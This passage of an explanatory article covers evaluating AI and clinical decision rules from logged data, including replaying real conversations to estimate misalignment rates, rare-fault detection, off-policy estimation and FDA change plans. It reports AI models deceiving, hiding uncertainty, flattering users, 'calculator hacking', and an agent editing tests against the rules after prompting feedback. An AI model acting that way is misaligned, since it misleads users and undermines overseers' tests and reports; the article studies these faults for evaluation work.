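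An individual forecast can still be far off. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a fault with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 could be forecast at anywhere from about 1 to 110. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely tied to tools and long tasks. Larger errors are to be expected for these faults, because two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

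Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error on faults such as deception rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, since a grader can hardly tell that a confident answer hides doubt when it can't see the reasoning that contains the doubt.

They then replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked the models the same way in 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because the WildChat replay picks up a general tendency that also predicts serious faults, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary ones,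 such as making things up.

The paper acknowledges that the judge, an OpenAI model, may score other OpenAI models more favorably. A second judge ranked the 15 models in nearly the same order, but it was also from OpenAI. Nobody has checked the rankings of the other companies' models against those companies' private traffic. For now, an outside auditor can use WildChat to compare models on common conversational faults, but not to estimate how an agent will behave with access to someone's files.

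### When the world does not respond

Replay has a similar weakness in tests of self-driving cars. Developers record the view from a car with a human driver and feed it to a new driving program. In an *open-loop* test, the program proposes a path at each moment, and the developers compare it with the path the human took. The program then receives the next recorded moment, regardless of what it proposed. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator moves the car as the program steers, so later inputs depend on earlier choices.

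Suppose a program steers two centimetres too far to the left every tenth of a second. It scores well in an open-loop test because every proposal is within two centimetres of the human's path. In a closed-loop test the errors add up, so after five seconds the car is a metre off course and may be in the next lane. Conversely, a program that safely overtakes a lorry gets a poor open-loop score if the human driver stayed behind it.

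A closed-loop test can still give the wrong result if the other road users only repeat their recorded movements. If the new program brakes for a pedestrian one second before the human did, the recorded car behind hits the test car. The test counts this as a crash, though a real driver would probably have slowed down and avoided it. Developers can replace the recorded cars with simulated drivers who react, but then the result depends on how those drivers behave, and a reckless program will look safe if they always give way.

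In these terms, Deployment Simulation is open-loop for users and closed-loop for tools. The simulated tools respond to what the coding agent does, but no user responds to the new reply. A model that is slightly too flattering might seem harmless in any one reply but still lead someone into a damaging conversation over 50 replies. OpenAI says simulating several turns did not noticeably improve its estimates in early experiments. That may be because simulated users were a poor substitute for real ones, or because most of the 20 faults show up within a single reply.

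The second replay of GPT-5.4 gives some idea of how much users' reactions matter. GPT-5.4's own conversations contain people's responses to its earlier replies, while GPT-5.2's contain responses to an older model. Switching between the two sets changed no fault's rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, which is reassuring for small updates, at least in the first three weeks.

New abilities are a bigger problem because they attract new uses. If a model can manage a bank account for the first time, old conversations will contain few requests to do so, because users knew the old model couldn't. Similarly, a tool on the ward might be so useful that doctors began using it for patients from other departments, whose records were never in the log. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well replay works when a model's abilities change suddenly. Changes in the news, the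 season or the connected software can also affect what the conversations contain.

### Faults too rare to appear

Replay can find only faults that occur in the conversations it samples. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. To have a 95% chance, OpenAI would need to replay about 30 million. Yet a service that handled a billion conversations would produce about 100 such faults, and if each one were catastrophic, a clean result from a million replays would be little comfort.

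The fault must also be recognised when it appears. An automated search that catches half of such cases would lower the chance of finding the fault from 10% to 5%. If a grader also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, it will produce about ten false alarms in a million conversations, and a single real case would be hard to pick out among them.

In its experiments, OpenAI did not expect to measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A new kind of fault had to be more common than that to be discovered. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that their search would find anything that occurred at least ten times. A fault with a rate of one in 35,000 would occur about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The search found nothing new, so they concluded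 that GPT-5.4 had no new fault more common than one in 35,000.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption about the search, and the evidence for that assumption is a single retrospective success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and the same search might miss a subtler fault that occurred just as often.

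To look for rarer faults, a team can replay more of the conversations where they are likely and then correct for the uneven sampling, as inverse propensity scoring does. Suppose a fault occurs only in conversations about medicine doses, which make up one in 1,000 conversations, and affects one in 10,000 of those. Its overall rate is one in 10 million. A random sample of a million conversations would probably contain no cases, but a million conversations about doses would contain about 100. Dividing the rate in that sample by 1,000 gives the overall rate.

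Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. It requires someone to guess which conversations are dangerous, as adversarial tests do, and OpenAI still runs those alongside replay. If the fault depends on an ability the old model lacked, there may be no old conversation that reveals it, however many OpenAI replays.

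## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

No replay or silent run can rule out every problem, so the hospital eventually has to decide with incomplete evidence. Five questions can help it choose its next step.

| Question | Next step if the answer is unfavourable |
|---|---|
| Do the logs contain the new rule's action for every kind of patient who would get it? | Narrow the change to patients the logs cover, or try the action on a few patients chosen at random |
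| Could a hidden cause make a harmful rule look helpful? | Gather more passive data, such as a natural experiment or a negative control. If there is none, randomise a few cases |
| Will staff respond differently? | Count the extra work in a silent trial, then let some staff see the outputs |
| How bad would an error be, and how soon could the hospital find and undo it? | Narrow the change, or run a randomised trial before adopting it |
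| What does waiting cost? | If the present rule is doing harm, start a small experiment now instead of collecting more of the same records |

If all the answers are favourable, the hospital can adopt the rule and monitor it. The first two questions come before any discussion of sample size, because more records of the same kind can't show the effect of an action nobody took or reveal a hidden cause.

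The fourth question is easy to answer too optimistically. The hospital can restore the old paging rule in minutes, but that wouldn't reverse any harm the new rule had already done. Suppose the new rule raised the rate of bad outcomes from 17% to 18.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this in a before-and-after comparison, the hospital would need about 10,000 patients under each rule. By then about 150 extra patients would have died or gone to intensive care.

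*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) recommends trials of new or high-risk models before deployment. It considers monitoring alone enough for low-risk models that have performed steadily and passed external validation.

### How precise is the estimate?

In the pilot with 1,000 patients, paging for every high-risk patient and no others had an estimated value of 0.848, compared with 0.831 for the pilot's own policy. The estimated gain is therefore 1.7 percentage points. To find its margin of error, analysts can give each patient a score of (wᵢ − 1)rᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight and rᵢ is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The average score is the gain, 0.017, and the standard deviation is 0.515. The 95% interval is

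0.017 ± 1.96 × 0.515/√1,000,

or about −1.5 to 4.9 points. If the estimate stayed at 1.7, an interval of this kind would exclude zero only with roughly 3,500 patients. Even then, a true gain of 1.7 points would give the hospital only an even chance of such a result, because the estimate is as likely to fall below 1.7 as above it. For an 80% chance, it would need about 7,200 patients.

A better estimator needs far fewer patients. The doubly robust method estimates the same gain from the same 1,000 patients, but its interval runs from 0.3 to 3.1 points, which excludes zero. Plain weighting is noisier because its total varies with the chance results of the lottery, and the doubly robust method removes most of that noise. Since the pilot's propensities are known, the hospital has good reason to prefer the doubly robust method. But the analysts should choose the estimator before seeing the results,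 or they could pick the one whose interval suits them.

### Requiring a guaranteed improvement

A cautious hospital might adopt a rule only if it is almost certain to be better. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate a lower bound on a new policy's value, which a user can compare with the value of the present policy. The simplest bound they consider is the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

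V ≥ V̂(IPS) − b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where b is the largest value a weighted outcome can take. In the pilot b is 1/0.75, or 1.33. With δ at 0.05, the bound is 0.848 − 0.052 = 0.796. This is below 0.831, so the hospital would keep the pilot's policy. If both values stayed the same, the bound would exceed 0.831 only after about 9,200 patients.

Rare actions require much more data. If the pilot had paged high-risk patients with probability 0.02, b would be 50, and getting the bound within 0.017 of the estimate would take about 13 million patients.

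Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by capping large weighted outcomes. A cap can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound, and it no longer depends on the largest possible value. They choose the cap using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest. In one test with 100,000 simulated records of a car trying to climb a hill, the estimated value was 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest possible weighted outcome was about 2.5 billion, but the largest observed was 316. The simple inequality gave a lower bound of −5.8 million, and the capped version gave 0.154.

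They also tested the method on a simulator based on data from a large company's website, where a policy chose up to 20 adverts for each user. The new policy increased clicks per user by about 12%, from 0.0765 to 0.086. The method needed 2 million user records to guarantee any improvement with 95% confidence, and even then the lower bound was only 0.077. The site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that many records in a week or two, but few hospitals could. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that such methods can need too much data to be practical in fields like robotics, and looks for approximate bounds that need less.

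*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by the same researchers, uses the bound to choose policies. The user sets a minimum value and an acceptable risk, and the algorithm's chance of returning a policy below that minimum is no higher than that risk.

This guarantee covers only chance variation, not hidden confounding or changes in how nurses respond. Missing overlap is a less serious problem because the method assumes the worst possible outcome for every untried action. The bound remains valid but may be too low to be useful.

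Waiting for stronger evidence can also harm patients. If the gain really is 1.7 percentage points and the hospital kept the pilot's policy for another 8,200 patients to satisfy the simple bound, about 140 more of them would die or go to intensive care than under the new rule. That may be acceptable before a change that could do serious harm, but it is harder to justify for a switch between two similar paging rules.

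### The smallest useful experiment

The hospital now proposes to page for every score of 50 or more. This differs from its present rule only for scores from 40 to 59, where the one-in-five lottery provides overlap and prevents hidden confounding. The main uncertainty is how nurses will respond to the extra pages.

Waiting could also harm patients. If a page prevents 5 bad outcomes per 100 patients, as in the example of a jump at 60, then not paging for 800 of the 1,000 patients from 50 to 59 leads to 40 avoidable bad outcomes in every 10,000 stays. The log isn't precise enough to confirm an effect of that size, because the estimate has a margin of error of 5.4 points if about 14% of these patients have a bad outcome.

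A sensible next step is to raise the chance of a page from one in five to one in two for scores from 50 to 59 and change nothing else, so that nobody becomes less likely to get a page. With 1,000 patients in this range, the margin of error falls from 5.4 points to 4.3, so the hospital needs about a third fewer patients for the same precision. The software has to save the new probability with each decision so that analysts know which odds applied.

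This experiment also tests how nurses cope with more pages, because the number of pages per 10,000 stays rises from 1,400 to 1,700, halfway to the new rule's 2,000. The simple queueing model with one emergency nurse predicts that the average wait in busy hours will rise from 17.5 minutes to about 26. If it rises to 35, the model underestimates the wait, and its 40-minute prediction for the full change is probably too low as well. The hospital could also narrow the change, for example by paging for everyone at 58 or above, where the evidence from the cut-off at 60 is strongest.

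One in two isn't always the best probability. Douglas and colleagues derive the logging policy that gives weighted estimates the smallest error. If designers know the target policy π and the success rate μ of each action, the log should contain each action with probability proportional to

π(a | x) √μ(a, x).

Suppose a company wants to estimate the click rate of a target policy that would show two items equally often, and users click on one 4% of the time and on the other 1%. The best policy for collecting the log shows the more popular item twice as often as the other. It gets more clicks than the target policy would (3.0% against 2.5%), and the variance of the estimate is about 10% lower than if the company had run the target policy itself. But the designers have to know the click rates first. Treating noisy guesses as exact increases the error, so Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling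 the guesses towards their average.

If designers have several candidate policies, they should replace π(a | x) with the square root of its average squared value across the candidates. Suppose the hospital thinks it is equally likely to want to evaluate cut-offs of 50, 55 and 60. Scores from 50 to 54 lead to a page under only one of these rules, and scores from 55 to 59 under two. If success rates are similar with and without a page, the hospital gets the best log by paging for about 41% of patients in the lower range and 59% in the upper one.

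### Shortening the trial that follows

The hospital may still want a randomised trial of the full rule, and it can make the trial much shorter by using what it knows about both rules. The two rules always do the same thing for scores below 40 and for scores of 60 or above, which account for 8,000 of every 10,000 stays. An ordinary comparison of the two groups' averages includes these patients, but their outcomes add only noise if each patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own page.

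Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, removes this noise by giving each case the weight

w = [π_new(a | x) − π_old(a | x)] / [p π_new(a | x) + (1 − p) π_old(a | x)],

where p is the share of cases assigned to the new policy. The weight is zero wherever the policies are equally likely to take the action. Jeunen proves that, after subtracting a suitable constant from the outcomes, this estimator never has a larger variance than the ordinary comparison.

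Suppose the rates of bad outcomes are 4% for scores below 40, 10% from 40 to 49, 14% from 50 to 59, and 20% at 60 or above. In a trial with 10,000 stays, half under each rule, the ordinary comparison has a margin of error of about 1.0 percentage point. Jeunen's weights reduce it to about 0.4 points, which the ordinary comparison would need seven times as many stays to match. Preventing 40 bad outcomes in 10,000 stays lowers the rate by only 0.4 points, which the ordinary comparison would probably miss.

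But the change may still affect patients for whom the rules agree. If extra pages for patients scoring 55 delay the nurse's visit to someone scoring 70, a comparison that leaves out the patient scoring 70 will miss the harm. To measure it, the hospital would have to switch all wards that share a nurse from one rule to the other together, for example by choosing a rule at random each week, and compare outcomes for all patients. It would then lose much of the benefit of comparing only patients for whom the rules disagree.

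Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, develop related estimators for systems that make several decisions about each user. In their example of a test between two identical systems, a weighted estimate gives the true difference of exactly zero, while the ordinary comparison is about as noisy as usual. They assume that decisions about one user don't affect another, and their estimators become the ordinary comparison when the systems have nothing in common.

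### Checking the evidence as it arrives

Hospitals want to look at a trial's results before it ends. If analysts check an ordinary 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points and stop as soon as it excludes zero, they will find a difference between two equally good rules about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) avoids this with *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that all contain the true value at once with a chosen probability, however often analysts look. Analysts list the candidate rules and calculate a sequence for each from the same log. They drop a rule when the top of its interval falls below the bottom of another's, and can stop when one rule is left. The probability of ever dropping the best rule is at most the chosen error rate, such as 5%.

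The intervals must be wider than ordinary ones to allow for the repeated checks, but the study can end early if the difference is clear. In Molitor's simulations, stopping early could save many observations compared with a sample size fixed in advance. When the two best rules are close, the study can take a long time, because halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

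The method still needs known propensities and overlap, and it assumes each rule's value stays constant. On a ward, a rule may work better in summer than during the flu season. The hospital should therefore be wary of stopping after a few good weeks, even if the statistical criterion for stopping is met.

### Randomising reviews of an AI agent's actions

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) checked off-policy estimates against the results of running each policy. They studied AI agents that handle customers' orders in τ-bench Retail, a benchmark with simulated customers. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, such as cancelling an order, a coin toss decided whether the action went ahead or a stronger model reviewed it first. The reviewer could approve the action, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

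The team wanted to evaluate policies that review only certain actions, such as looking up order details. In a long task, few runs match such a policy at every step. The researchers therefore modelled b(h; π), the amount by which a review after history h changes the chance of success if policy π makes all later decisions. With Aₜ equal to 1 if a review took place at step t, and Y for the final outcome, the policy's value is

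V(π) = E[ Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) b(Hₜ; π) ].

This adds the estimated effect of each review that the policy would have ordered but the coin toss did not, and subtracts the estimated effect of each review that the coin toss ordered but the policy would have skipped.

The team used 2,280 runs of an agent based on GPT-5 nano to make off-policy estimates of how much nine review policies would improve on no reviews. They then tested each policy directly in 456 runs. Both methods showed a gain for all nine, and for eight, the direct result fell within the 95% interval of the off-policy estimate. The direct tests took 4,104 runs, while the team can reuse the original 2,280 to evaluate other policies.

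This result is encouraging, but the test was not very strict. With 456 runs of each of two policies, the margin of error for the difference between their success rates can be as large as 6.5 points, so the comparison could miss moderate errors. Sawarni and colleagues also warn that their intervals are reliable only if the model of b has the right form. They used fairly small models on benchmarks that may already be easy for the best models.

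The randomised data also show where reviews are useful. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing all actions involving time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing only the tool that builds timestamps raised it by 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). The team looked at 49 groups of actions without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a few results like this could be due to chance. They recommend confirming them in separate trials.

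Randomising feedback can also reveal when an agent is easiest to mislead. In coding tasks, researchers sometimes gave an agent based on Qwen3.5 Flash feedback that encouraged it to edit the tests, which was against the rules. This feedback raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when one attempt was left, though the uncertainty intervals overlap.

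### What regulators ask for

A company may need permission before changing a medical AI product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get approval for some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and their possible effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device application, and the company can then make the listed changes without applying again for each one.

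For the paging tool, a plan might allow the manufacturer to set the cut-off anywhere between 50 and 60. It could require a silent run at each hospital, a limit on pages per shift, and a return to the old cut-off if nurses' response times exceed a set limit. The FDA's guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). An FDA official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said that companies keep proposing plans for changes that don't need an application at all.

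Fosset and colleagues describe how such a plan might work for a sepsis model. After three months, the model's predictions become less accurate for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off alerts for that group, finds that a workflow change has altered the timing of the inputs, and recalibrates the model. The new version runs silently for seven days before the alerts return. A week is probably enough to find a broken data feed, but it will include too few deaths to show whether patients do better. If the problem might have harmed patients, Fosset and colleagues recommend a new trial that measures outcomes as well as accuracy. If a guideline changes the definition of sepsis, they would pause the model until a full trial shows that it still works.

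The FDA is also considering how to test and monitor devices that use generative AI, and in August it asked for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026).

Permission to sell or change a device doesn't mean anyone has shown that it helps patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices and published results for 12. Only three had a trial whose main outcome was something patients would notice directly, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the other trials measured accuracy. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that most devices reach the market because they are similar to an existing one, and that FDA guidance recommends trials but doesn't require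 them, even for high-risk technologies.

Three is the number of devices that researchers tested in this way, whether or not the devices worked. The count may be too low, because the team could have missed trials that began after authorisation or used another name. It found trials by following links in the FDA's summaries, and found publications by running automated searches for device and company names. Still, the true number would have to be many times higher for most of these devices to have any public evidence that they improve patients' health.
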